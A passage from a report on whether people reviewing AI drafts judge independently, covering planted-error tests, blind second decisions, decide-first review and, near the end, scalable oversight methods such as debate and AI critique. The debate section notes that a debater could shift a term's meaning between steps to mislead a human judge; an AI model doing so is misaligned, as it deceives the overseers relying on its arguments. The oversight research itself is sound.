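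For the two-page refusal whose stated facts are all correct, we can conclude from the same figures only that a typical reviewer would have missed a wrong draft half the time. Researchers can learn more about individuals by having each person judge a case before and after seeing advice. *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) did this with 372 Danish doctors. But an officer who has seen only the finished draft leaves no earlier judgment to compare with the signed one.

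## Testing reviewers with planted errors and blind second decisions

An organisation can test how its staff respond to wrong drafts by putting known mistakes into some drafts and seeing who corrects them. It can also have a second qualified person decide a sample of cases without seeing the draft. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that, for the EU's AI Act, ordinary compliance checks can't easily settle the question these tests address. While the Act was still a proposal, Walter (2023), in *Human Oversight Done Right*, argued for testing every high-risk use of AI to see whether human oversight prevents harm.

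### False weapons at airport checkpoints

Airports have tested security screeners with planted threats for at least two decades. Screeners look at X-rays of passengers' bags and decide within seconds whether each might contain a weapon or a bomb. Hardly any do, and people searching for something rare miss it more often. Threat image projection adds a stored image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and records whether the screener spots it. Screeners therefore see threats more often and get feedback, and the airport can calculate each screener's hit rate. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

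*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport. Fifty-one screeners rated 600 of the airport's projected images and found 34% unrealistic. Some images showed a bomb floating at an odd angle, and others showed a gun on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it.

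Unrealistic images should be easier to spot, so the 88% probably overstates how many real weapons the screeners would find. Even if screeners caught all of the 34% of images rated unrealistic, they must have caught (88 − 34)/66, or about 82%, of the rest. Screeners who do well on projected images also do better on a certification test, so the hit rates are useful for comparing screeners.

It is harder to say whether the system helps screeners find real bombs, because so few turn up. Riz à Porta and colleagues infer that it does from research on rare targets and feedback. The US record is mixed. According to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, nearly 14% of US airports submitted no projection results in 2013. Officials blamed this partly on new X-ray machines that were incompatible with the software. In 2017, government inspectors' covert tests still found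 deficiencies in screeners' performance, according to a later GAO report.

### Choosing the mistakes

An office that plants errors in AI drafts should copy mistakes its AI system has made, which it can collect from past corrections and successful appeals. To record them, it could adapt the form that UC Davis doctors used to rate AI-drafted notes in a study by Taylor and colleagues. The doctors sorted errors into accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations and bias, and rated the potential harm of each from 0 to 5. With similar records, the office could plant each kind of serious error about as often as it occurs naturally.

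The planted errors should also be plausible. *LLM-assisted medical documentation*, a study of AI-assisted notes in eye care, gives the example of a six-month follow-up for a glaucoma patient who doesn't reliably follow treatment and should return in three months. In an immigration refusal, a wrong date could turn a two-month gap in employment into a one-year gap, or the draft could apply an outdated rule.

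Software can then plant an error in, say, one draft in 50, chosen at random, without warning the reviewer. When the reviewer signs one of these drafts, the software holds the document back and checks whether the error is still there. If it is, the software records a miss, restores the correct text and returns the document to the reviewer. The software should record a catch only if the reviewer corrected the planted error, not if they merely reworded the passage.

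The office also has to record false alarms on sound drafts, because an officer who sends back every draft would catch every planted error without telling sound drafts from flawed ones. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* lists false alarms as one of the four outcomes of a screening decision.

Planted errors can show whether clinicians are checking selectively for good reason or being complacent, which surveys can't. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, clinicians said they verified about 70% of AI-drafted content on average, but the survey could not show which of these explained the rest. A hospital could plant some errors in passages where its tool often goes wrong, such as medication doses, and some elsewhere. Clinicians who check selectively would catch most of the wrong doses and fewer of the other errors, while complacent ones would miss many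 of both.

### How many planted errors are enough

An officer who catches all 20 planted errors could have been lucky and have a true catch rate below 100%. At 95% confidence, the lower limit on that rate is 86%, the value of p for which p²⁰ = 0.05. If the officer had missed two of the 20, the lower limit would be 72%. To support a claim that the rate is at least 95%, the officer would have to catch 59 errors in a row.

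Planting 20 errors at a rate of one per 50 drafts takes 1,000 drafts. The officer who signed 120 refusals a day would get through them in under nine working days. A judge who signs five reasoned decisions a week would need almost four years, and by then the AI system and the judge's habits might both have changed. The court could plant an error in one draft in ten and finish in 40 weeks, but the judge might start to expect them.

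Exposing someone who isn't checking at all takes far fewer tests. A careful reviewer who catches 80% of errors would miss three in a row with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%, while a rubber-stamper is certain to miss all three. Three misses are 125 times as likely from the rubber-stamper. In the example at the start of this report, a hundred approvals in a row were only 59 times as likely, and that calculation depended on knowing the AI's error rate. Planted errors remove the need to know that rate because the tester already knows which drafts are wrong.

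These calculations assume that the errors are equally hard to find and that catching one doesn't affect the chance of catching the next. A careful reviewer could miss three unusually subtle errors. An office can allow for this by giving the same errors to many reviewers and recording how often each error is missed. US airport officials do something similar with their image library. They may replace a threat that nearly everyone spots, and they re-examine one that screeners often miss in case it is unrealistically difficult.

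If an office can't test each officer enough times, it can pool the results. Suppose 20 officers see 20 planted errors each and catch 320 of the 400. The office's catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 76% to 84%. But the rate would also be 80% if 16 officers caught every error and four caught none, and an applicant whose file went to one of those four would get no protection from the other 16.

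### Draft One's trained squirrels

Draft One can also insert errors, but they are much easier to spot. Axon lets a department turn on a setting that adds absurd sentences to a draft. In one of its examples, an international spy network turns out to be a group of highly trained squirrels. In another, a criminal's sentence is to walk the plank in a community pool. The officer can't submit the report or copy the full draft until these sentences are gone.

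An officer has to look through the text to find the squirrels, which is more than a signature requires. But anyone can recognize these absurd sentences without playing the recording or remembering the incident. An officer who removes every squirrel could still leave in a statement that the suspect reached "into" his waistband when he actually reached "toward" it.

The setting also leaves little evidence for anyone checking later. An officer who tries to submit a report with an absurd sentence still in it gets an error message and can then look for the sentence. The log entries that Axon describes don't include these failed attempts. The software adds the absurd sentences after it saves the original draft, so comparing that draft with the signed report won't show them either. A defence lawyer might learn from the settings log that the feature was on, but could infer only that the officer had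 found and deleted the absurd sentences.

Blocking submission is still a good idea, and it would work for realistic errors too. When an officer first tries to submit a report, the software could record whether the officer caught the planted error, then block the report if the error is still there. The department could then measure how well its officers check reports without letting a planted error reach a prosecutor.

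### Missing facts

A test that contained only false statements would leave out many of the errors that matter. *For the record* cites research in which AI scribes invented something in 1.47% of clinical note sentences and left relevant content from 3.45% of transcript sentences out of the notes. The researchers judged that 44% of the inventions and 16.7% of the omissions could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. These serious inventions affected about 0.65% of note sentences, and the serious omissions affected about 0.58% of transcript sentences. A transcript usually has many more sentences than the note based on it, so serious omissions probably outnumbered serious inventions.

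Omissions are harder to catch because they leave no trace in the text. They are also harder to plant, because deleting a sentence doesn't always make a draft wrong. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI drafts that found six omissions and one invented statement. Six physicians had also written notes from scratch for the same cases, and 21 of the 36 notes left out the same item as the AI. A physician who didn't restore one of those items may have thought it unimportant. The invented statement described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied, and all the physicians removed it except the least experienced one.

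Before planting an omission, an office could ask several experienced people to write reasons for the case without seeing the draft, then delete from the draft only a fact that nearly all of them included. It should also report catch rates for omissions separately from those for false statements. An officer who catches ten of ten false statements and three of ten omissions has an overall catch rate of 65%, which understates how well the officer catches false statements and overstates how well they catch omissions.

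### Deciding again without the draft

A blind second decision tests reviewers without planted errors. The office randomly samples cases that reviewers decided with an AI draft and gives each file to another qualified person, without the draft, the signed decision or any hint of the outcome. The second person's decision suggests what a reviewer would have decided without the draft. Because this person has to read the file, they may also find facts that are missing from the draft and that the signer overlooked.

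Qualified people often disagree, so one different answer doesn't show that the signer was careless. The office needs to know how often two people disagree when neither has seen a draft. It can find out by also giving each file to a third person. Suppose it does this with 200 applications and gets the following invented results.

| | Agreed with the second officer | Reached a different conclusion from the AI draft |
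|---|---|---|
| Third officer, without the draft | 168 (84%) | 40 (20%) |
| Signer, with the draft | 162 (81%) | 6 (3%) |

The second officer also reached a different conclusion from the draft in 40 cases.

When an AI system agrees with officers about as often as they agree with each other, agreement rates can't distinguish signers who judge independently from those who approve every draft. In the first column, signers agreed with the second officer almost as often as the third officer did, which alone would suggest that the draft had hardly any influence. But the AI's conclusions matched the second officer's in 160 cases, so a signer who approved every draft unread would have agreed with that officer 80% of the time.

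The second column shows that officers working without the draft departed from its conclusion in a fifth of cases, while signers did so in 3%. If the officers were otherwise alike, the draft changed the outcome of at least 34 applications. The signers might still have been right to follow it, since the draft might have covered something the unaided officers missed. A panel of senior officers could decide the disputed cases, again without knowing who gave which answer. If the panel mostly sided with the AI, the department would have an accurate process but little evidence that the signers exercised independent judgment.

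### Cost, deception and danger

Blind second decisions repeat the work the AI was supposed to save, for a sample of files. If an unaided decision takes 45 minutes, giving 200 files to two officers each takes 300 hours. A department that decides 10,000 applications a year and saves half an hour on each saves 5,000 hours, so the exercise uses 6% of the saving. This partly answers Relins and Birks's argument that an institution cannot both save time and carry out real review. The department can check whether its reviewers catch errors and keep most of the time saved. If they don't catch errors, it may have to give up much of the saving to fix the problem.

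Planted errors take less staff time per test, but they involve deceiving employees. The objection is weaker if management announces the programme in advance, keeping only the timing and location of the errors secret. Screeners, for example, know that some of the weapons they see are fictional. The ICO treats such tests as optional for organisations. Staff are more likely to accept the tests if they learn the result at once and a single miss leads to training rather than punishment.

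The danger to other people is a stronger objection. A projected gun that a screener misses was never in the bag, but a wrong dose planted in a real patient's record stays there until the software removes it. If the software fails, the hospital has created the harm it was trying to prevent. A planted detail could also stay in a police officer's memory and come out in testimony. The risks of testing reviewers this way would outweigh the benefits for urgent prescriptions, where even a short delay matters.

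Invented files avoid most of this danger. Airports can prepare complete X-ray images of bags with a threat inside and check that each one looks realistic before using it. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that this works only where screeners can't see that the image doesn't match the bag in front of them. An immigration officer who never meets applicants could receive an entirely fictional application. But a doctor would know at once that they had never seen the patient, so a hospital would have to test doctors on simulated consultations or on real notes with strong safeguards.

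People may also review more carefully when they expect a test. This mostly benefits an office that plants errors all year. AHRQ, a US health research agency, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when an AI system rarely makes mistakes. If 0.5% of drafts are wrong, planting errors in another 2% makes wrong drafts five times as common and gives reviewers more reason to check. But the catch rate applies only while the programme is running, so a department can't use it to defend decisions its officers signed before the tests began.

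Reviewers can also learn to recognise tests. US airport staff used to run covert tests in which role players carried prohibited items through checkpoints. When a contractor ran the same tests at 40 airports in 2015, screeners did worse than they had with the local testers, according to GAO. Officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. One small airport had trouble finding role players its screeners wouldn't recognise. An office should therefore have outsiders choose and plant the errors, and compare the results with those from its own tests.

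### From a test score to a disputed file

If the officer who signed the two-page refusal had caught 20 planted errors out of 20 that month, that would be good evidence that the officer usually checked drafts. If the AI's drafts were wrong 5% of the time and the officer caught 80% of the errors, about 1% of the drafts the officer approved would have been wrong, compared with 5% for an officer who approved every draft. The applicant's lawyer could reply that the officer signed this refusal at the end of a long day, or that the mistake in it was an omission, while all the planted errors were false statements. If the log showed that the officer never opened the application, the perfect score would be very weak evidence that the officer had checked this refusal.

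The department could also give the disputed file to someone who has not seen the draft or the refusal. If that person refused the application too, the department would have a better reason to stand by the outcome, but it would still not know whether the first officer had judged the application independently or only signed the draft.

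## Recording a judgment before the AI draft is shown

A department can learn an officer's own view of an application by asking for it before showing the AI's draft. In decide-first review, the officer reads the file and enters a conclusion with brief reasons. The software locks and time-stamps this entry, and only then displays the draft. The officer can still change their mind, but must record the change and the reason. Researchers use the same sequence, called a judge-advisor system, to measure how much people rely on advice, as in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026).

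*DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) presents software from Australia's national science agency for assessing documents such as grant proposals and research papers. Reviewers must finish their own evaluation before they can see the AI's. The software then shows the two side by side, highlights the differences, and supports each of the AI's points with excerpts from the document. Reviewers can flag bad reasoning, and an audit log records what they do. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the tool on one research paper but did not test whether deciding first improved reviewers' decisions.

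### What the first entry adds

Suppose officers decide 200 applications this way, with the following invented results.

| First entry | After seeing the draft | Cases | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the draft | Kept | 159 | The officer reached this conclusion before seeing the draft |
| Disagreed with the draft | Changed | 35 | The officer gave up their own conclusion for the AI's |
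| Disagreed with the draft | Kept | 5 | The officer held to their own conclusion against the AI's |
| Agreed with the draft | Changed | 1 | The officer rejected a conclusion they had at first shared with the AI |

An ordinary edit trace would show only that officers decided 194 applications as the draft proposed and overrode it in six. It could not distinguish the 159 decisions that already matched the draft from the 35 that officers changed to match it. Blind second decisions could reveal that the draft had changed about 35 outcomes, but not which ones. With locked entries, an applicant's lawyer could find out which group the disputed file belongs to.

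The logged reasons help with the second row when they give a checker something to look up. For example, an officer might write that the draft cites a rule they had overlooked, rather than just "agree on reflection."

The first row is also weaker evidence than it seems, because an officer can agree with a draft's conclusion without checking its reasons. The officer in Kémy Adé's case could have entered "refuse, duties don't match" and then signed a letter describing an electrician's job. A checker should therefore compare the officer's first reasons with those in the signed letter. The time stamp also doesn't prove the officer worked unaided, since they could have pasted the file into another chatbot before recording the judgment.

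### Keeping the officer's answer from the AI

Agreement between the officer and the AI means little if the AI has seen the officer's answer. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) found this problem among 70 American doctors who diagnosed patients from written descriptions with help from a specially instructed version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis first. The other group wrote down their own answers, then pasted them into the AI system along with the patient's description.

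The instructions told the AI to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's answers. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the AI had received the doctor's answers, compared with 3% when it had not. The effect on the AI's recommended next steps was similar but smaller, with complete overlap in 52% of cases when it had received the answers and 24% when it had not.

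An office using such a system would overcount the cases in which the officer and the AI agreed from the start. The officer might also take the AI's agreement as confirmation when the draft partly repeated the officer's own view. Newer models may be less easily swayed than GPT-4, but an office need not rely on that. Its software can generate and save the draft before the officer types anything, and keep it hidden until the officer's entry is locked.

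### Whether deciding first improves decisions

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer probably helps. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of product reviews swayed people more when they came before the reviews themselves. Seeing the AI's answer first can also distract experts from information the AI lacks. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, an INSEAD working paper, reports that radiologists made less use of a patient's clinical history when they also saw an AI prediction based on the X-ray. Some reduction was reasonable because the prediction made the X-ray more informative, but the actual reduction was about 2.6 times what was justified under the researchers' model.

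Several earlier experiments favoured deciding first. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 online participants tried to pick the ingredient in a meal that contributed the most carbohydrate. Some saw the AI's suggestion immediately. Others saw it only after doing one of three things: making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. When the AI was wrong, these three groups together picked the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. But people with no AI help were right 49% of the time on the same meals. Across all meals, having people decide first, wait or click made no significant difference.

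The strongest support comes from *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, in which physicians made diagnoses while thinking aloud. Those who received AI advice after making an initial diagnosis were the most accurate, and those who received no advice were the least accurate. The physicians who made a diagnosis before seeing the advice also processed the clinical information more thoroughly and were better at telling good advice from bad. But thinking aloud may have helped them engage with the advice, and few people do it at work.

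*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the benefit of judging first can disappear once people see the AI's advice. In the study, 150 people read witness statements and judged how likely defendants were to be guilty. In the one case where the AI was wrong, 66% of those who judged before seeing its advice were right, compared with 37% of those who saw the advice first. After the first group saw the wrong advice, only 43% of them were right. This was not significantly better than the other group, 34% of whom were right when asked to confirm or change the AI's assessment.

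Experts can have the opposite problem and stick to their first answers. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who decided first changed only 70 of 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's, 65 of them to match the AI. They kept about 95% of the answers that had differed from the AI's, although the AI was more accurate than they were. When they reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion than radiologists who saw the AI's answers from the start.

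Both groups of radiologists ended up about equally accurate, at 91% when the AI went first and 90% when the radiologist did. Everett and colleagues also found no significant difference in overall scores. Across 254 cases, doctors averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they did. The doctors who went first had averaged 75% before seeing the AI's analysis. The trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about ten points between the two orders.

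On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). These are the parts of the answer that most directly affect a patient. The AI scored 87% on its own, so doctors had more to gain by following it than by resisting it. The AI-first group also asked the AI more follow-up questions, which may explain part of the gap. Seeing the AI's analysis second still helped doctors, who improved their answers on diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12.

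A trial published in November 2026 found no benefit from deciding first when the AI fails, which is when it should be most useful. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but its accuracy in the trial fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, then 50%, and finally zero.

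In the last ten recordings, physicians who had decided first gave the right final answer 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. A gap that large in one block of recordings would occur about 9% of the time if the order made no difference, judging by the spread of scores that Schlicker and colleagues report. The trial is therefore weak evidence that deciding first does harm, and it provides no evidence that deciding first protects patients from a failing AI.

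The physicians' first answers did not become significantly less accurate as the AI got worse, but their confidence in those answers fell. The physicians were often right at first and then deferred to an AI that was always wrong. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable. The researchers suggest that being told the AI was 96% accurate may have led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

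### When the best evidence and the best decisions conflict

Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's answer leaves the best evidence of independent judgment, but it may not produce the best decisions. Fogliato and colleagues looked separately at findings on which radiologists seldom disagree, so the right answers were fairly certain. When the AI was right, radiologists who saw its answers first were 96% accurate, and those who decided first were 94% accurate. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%.

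On these figures, seeing the AI's output first gains two points when the AI is right and loses four when it is wrong, so it is better overall if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. At 94% accuracy, which the AI achieved across all findings, the advantage would be about 1.6 points. Differences this small could be due to chance. In general, though, a more accurate AI makes fewer mistakes, so a procedure that makes people slower to accept its answers has fewer chances to help.

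Whether an institution should record a person's judgment before or after showing them the AI draft depends on what it claims about its decisions. A hospital that claims only to give accurate diagnoses can reasonably choose whichever order is more accurate. An immigration department that tells applicants an officer judged their case needs evidence for that claim, and may have to accept a small loss of accuracy to get it. It could reduce the loss by telling officers how accurate the AI has been on similar files and having a senior officer decide cases where the officer and the AI still disagree.

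First entries can also help an organisation notice that its AI is failing, even if its staff don't. Suppose physicians are right 75% of the time unaided on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent of the AI's. Their first entries would match the AI's answers in 70% of cases if the AI were right 90% of the time, but in only 25% if it were always wrong. A hospital tracking this agreement rate would quickly notice such a drop. The drop would be much smaller if the hospital tracked only final decisions, because physicians who defer to the AI agree with it even when it is wrong.

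### Time, monitoring and token entries

In the trials, deciding first took little extra time. Fogliato and colleagues found that both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray. In the diagnosis trial, deciding first took 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could have been due to chance. The difference rose to 92 seconds and became statistically significant after the researchers excluded six doctors who had not always followed the procedure. All six were in the group that had to decide first, and some had pasted in only the patient's description without their own answers.

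But everyone in these trials had to study the case, whichever order they followed. In an office where officers usually read only the AI's draft, deciding first would take much longer because they would have to start reading the files. If average handling time triples when an office introduces the procedure, that is some evidence that officers were not reading the files before, although writing down reasons also takes time.

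Officers in a hurry may make a token first entry. If the AI recommends refusal in 70% of cases, an officer who types "refuse, insufficient evidence" every time will agree with it 70% of the time without opening a file. A checker should therefore look at how the officer's entries vary between files, especially where the AI recommended approval. Requiring a page reference with each entry would at least make the officer open the file.

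Staff may dislike the procedure even when it works. Participants in the carbohydrate experiment disliked being slowed down, according to Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, though the article also quotes a researcher who thinks professionals in medicine or law may be more willing to accept it. Their willingness could still fade over time. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) notes that most tests of such measures have lasted a single session. Those tests do not show whether a reviewer would still write thoughtful first entries after a year, or whether the practice would help preserve skills that people lose when AI does the first assessment.

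Managers can also use the records to see every time an officer's first answer differed from the AI's. If they treat these differences as mistakes, officers will learn to predict the AI's answer instead of giving their own. Lawyers may use the records too. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that researchers have found that doctors who disagree with AI could face a greater risk of losing a malpractice suit. A doctor who knows this has a reason to switch to the AI's diagnosis once it appears, or to make the first entry vague enough to fit either answer. An office can limit the pressure from managers by using the records to audit its process and not to rank individuals, but it can't promise to keep the records out of court.

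### Using the procedure on a random sample

An office could require officers to record a decision first in only a random sample of cases, and show them the AI's draft immediately in the rest. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a similar proposal to check random samples of medical AI's work, although it would audit the AI, not the people using it.

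Suppose deciding first used up the half-hour that AI saved on each of the 10,000 applications in the previous section's example. Requiring it for every file would cancel the saving, but requiring it for 5% of files would take 250 hours, slightly less than the blind second decisions would take. For those 500 files, the department would learn what the responsible officers decided before seeing the draft and how often they then changed their minds.

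Because the department would choose the sample at random, it would also be running an experiment. Senior officers could check some decisions from both groups, without knowing which group each came from, to find out which order produces fewer errors with the department's own staff and AI system. The results would be better guidance than a trial with heart sounds or dogs' X-rays. If errors were equally common in both groups, the department could use decide-first review more widely without worrying that it was making decisions worse.

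A sample provides much less evidence about any one disputed file. With a 5% sample, there is a one in 20 chance that the officer who signed the two-page refusal recorded a judgment first. Entries in other files would show how that officer decides when required to go first, but the officer may decide differently when a finished draft is already on the screen.

The department might try to cover the cases that matter most by requiring officers to record a judgment first whenever the hidden draft recommends refusal. Officers would soon realise that a request to decide first meant the AI had recommended refusal, and that knowledge would influence their judgment. To avoid this, the department would have to include enough files where the draft recommends approval that officers could infer nothing about the draft from the request.

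## Where scalable oversight depends on human judgment

AI companies also rely on human reviewers, whose verdicts they use to train their models. An immigration officer who approves a bad draft harms one applicant, but if the people judging a model's answers keep approving the same kind of mistake, the model learns to make it. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue in *AI alignment is a human problem* that human judgments enter every stage of training, from choosing the data to auditing the finished system, and that researchers have done strikingly little to examine them.

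Judging model outputs is also getting harder. A rater, who is paid to do it, can easily tell whether a recipe leaves out nuts as requested, but may be unable to tell whether a long research report contains a subtle flaw. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI on tasks they could not reliably check unaided. Most of these methods give the rater more AI-written text to read, such as a critique or a pair of opposing arguments. The rater can then adopt that text without assessing it, as an officer can with a draft refusal.

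### What the person reads and decides

In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater compares two or more answers to the same request. Developers train a reward model to predict which answers raters prefer, then train the AI to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Scalable oversight methods can keep the rater's judgment but change what the rater reads first.

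| Method | What the person reads first | What the person decides | Training signal if the person adopts what they read |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Competing AI answers, often with reasons | Which answer is better | A reward for the answer that sounds more convincing |
| AI critique | An AI answer and an AI-written account of its faults | How good the answer is | The critic's opinion, labelled as a human one |
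| Debate | Two AI systems' arguments for opposite answers | Which side is right | A reward for the more persuasive side |
| Recursive methods | AI arguments about one small part of the problem, or an AI critique of another critique | Whether that part or that critique is right | The AI's view of the part, on which the verdict on the whole then rests |

A person can most easily copy the AI's judgment when it provides a critique, because there is only one opinion to copy. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant. In a debate the two sides disagree, so the person has to choose. Supporters also expect the truth to have an advantage, because each AI system gains by exposing flaws in the other's case and a false claim should be harder to defend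 than to refute.

In recursive debate, the AI systems narrow their disagreement to smaller and smaller questions, and a person judges only the last one. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) warn in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that a debater could define a term differently in different steps. In an immigration case, "employment" might mean full-time work in one step and any paid work in another, and a person who saw only the final step would not notice.

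In another recursive method, people judge critiques of critiques. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) suggests that this helps because people are better at comparing two things than at rating one, and because their attention moves from specific details to general principles. But that shift in attention also makes them less likely to notice a missing detail.

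### One adviser or two

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, compared debate with a single adviser. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical. In each session, a participant judged whether a factual claim about the disease was true, discussed it with AI for three rounds, and then judged it again. Two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides in 448 sessions. In another 448, one copy argued for a randomly chosen side, so it was wrong about half the time.

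Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Combining the detailed results shows that these judges ended up right 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong. In the 140 sessions where the judge began with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, the judge still had the right answer at the end only 49% of the time.

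Researchers call the single-adviser arrangement consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position. That includes an officer with an AI-drafted refusal. Real AI systems, however, are usually right more than half the time.

A larger study published in October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues), found a similar pattern. It tested 507 people on obscure topics in science and technology, such as mirror life. About half began with a false belief about the topic. Those who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 41.3% to 57.6%, while those with a single adviser fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

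The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but the final score of 57.6% was unimpressive. The percentages imply that 92 people judged these debates, and a group that size could easily score that well by guessing. The nine-point gap between the two groups' final scores could also be due to chance. The study is better evidence that debate can correct false beliefs than that it makes people reliable judges of unfamiliar subjects.

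### Accurate verdicts that teach the model nothing

The main reply to worries about copying is that scalable oversight needs verdicts to be accurate but doesn't need them to be independent. Unlike an applicant, who may have a right to an officer's own judgment, a model in training has no right to a rater's. If raters who rely heavily on AI give better verdicts than raters who don't, the developer seems to have no reason to object.

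Accuracy is the wrong measure of a rater's verdicts if most of the answers are right, because training depends on right answers earning more reward than wrong ones. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are right and a rater approves every answer. The rater's verdicts are 90% accurate, but right and wrong answers earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the verdicts.

We can use the results from Rahman and colleagues to estimate how much judges would affect the reward. The last column below assumes that judges would behave as they did in the experiment even if the model were right 90% of the time.

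| Type of review | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | Accuracy if 90% of answers are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving everything | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 90% |
| Single adviser | 84% | 63% | 21 points | 79% |
| Debate | 70% | 30% | 40 points | 70% |

A developer who chose the most accurate verdicts would pick the rater who approves everything. Debate is the least accurate, but it separates right answers from wrong ones almost twice as well as a single adviser. Real judges would probably trust a better adviser more, which would make their verdicts more accurate but even less useful for training. To choose verdicts for training, a developer needs to know how often judges reject wrong answers, which is close to this report's definition of independent judgment.

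People can also appear to supervise an AI system well without assessing its reasoning. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a language model answered difficult questions better than the people or the model did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias* (2026). On factual questions, participants who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model, and those who exchanged none did best. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't.

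Deferring to an AI only when one doesn't know the answer works well on easy questions. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20% of a set of two-option questions and guesses the rest, while the AI is right 70% of the time. Alone, the person scores 60%. If they defer instead of guessing, they score 76%, which also beats the AI. But if the questions become so hard that the person knows only 1% of the answers, the combined score falls to 70.3%, and the person catches almost none of the AI's errors.

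Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received research suggestions from GPT-4. Those who received suggestions were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't and 75% for GPT-4 itself.

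The research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. Some found nothing that contradicted the AI and took that as confirmation. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided."

### Showing evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tried to find out which parts of an AI system's output help raters. They asked people to check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 80.6% for the majority verdict of several raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the raters' majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

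The researchers then gave separate groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output. On the 280 uncertain sentences, showing raters only search results and quoted evidence raised their individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Accuracy improved where the AI's hidden verdict was right and did not detectably fall where it was wrong. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict scored 84% to 86% on sentences the AI had judged correctly, but did significantly worse than unaided raters on those it had misjudged.

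One group saw two full AI analyses, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. They did about as well as unaided raters, whether the fact-checker was right or wrong. The opposing arguments may have offset each other, or the raters may have ignored both. Offsetting a misleading argument only returns people to their unaided judgment, so they would still be guessing on questions they can't answer unaided. For debate to work on those questions, raters have to side with the better-supported argument more often than with the other.

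Overall accuracy reached 91.3%, the best result in the study, when raters who saw only the evidence judged the uncertain sentences. In a later round, unaided raters from the same pool had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% across all the sentences, perhaps through practice. On the uncertain sentences, evidence no longer helped raters, and seeing the AI's full analysis with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A developer would therefore have to keep retesting its raters.

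Jain and colleagues note that CriticGPT, a 2024 system for finding errors in AI output, outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

### What the UK safety case assumes about human error

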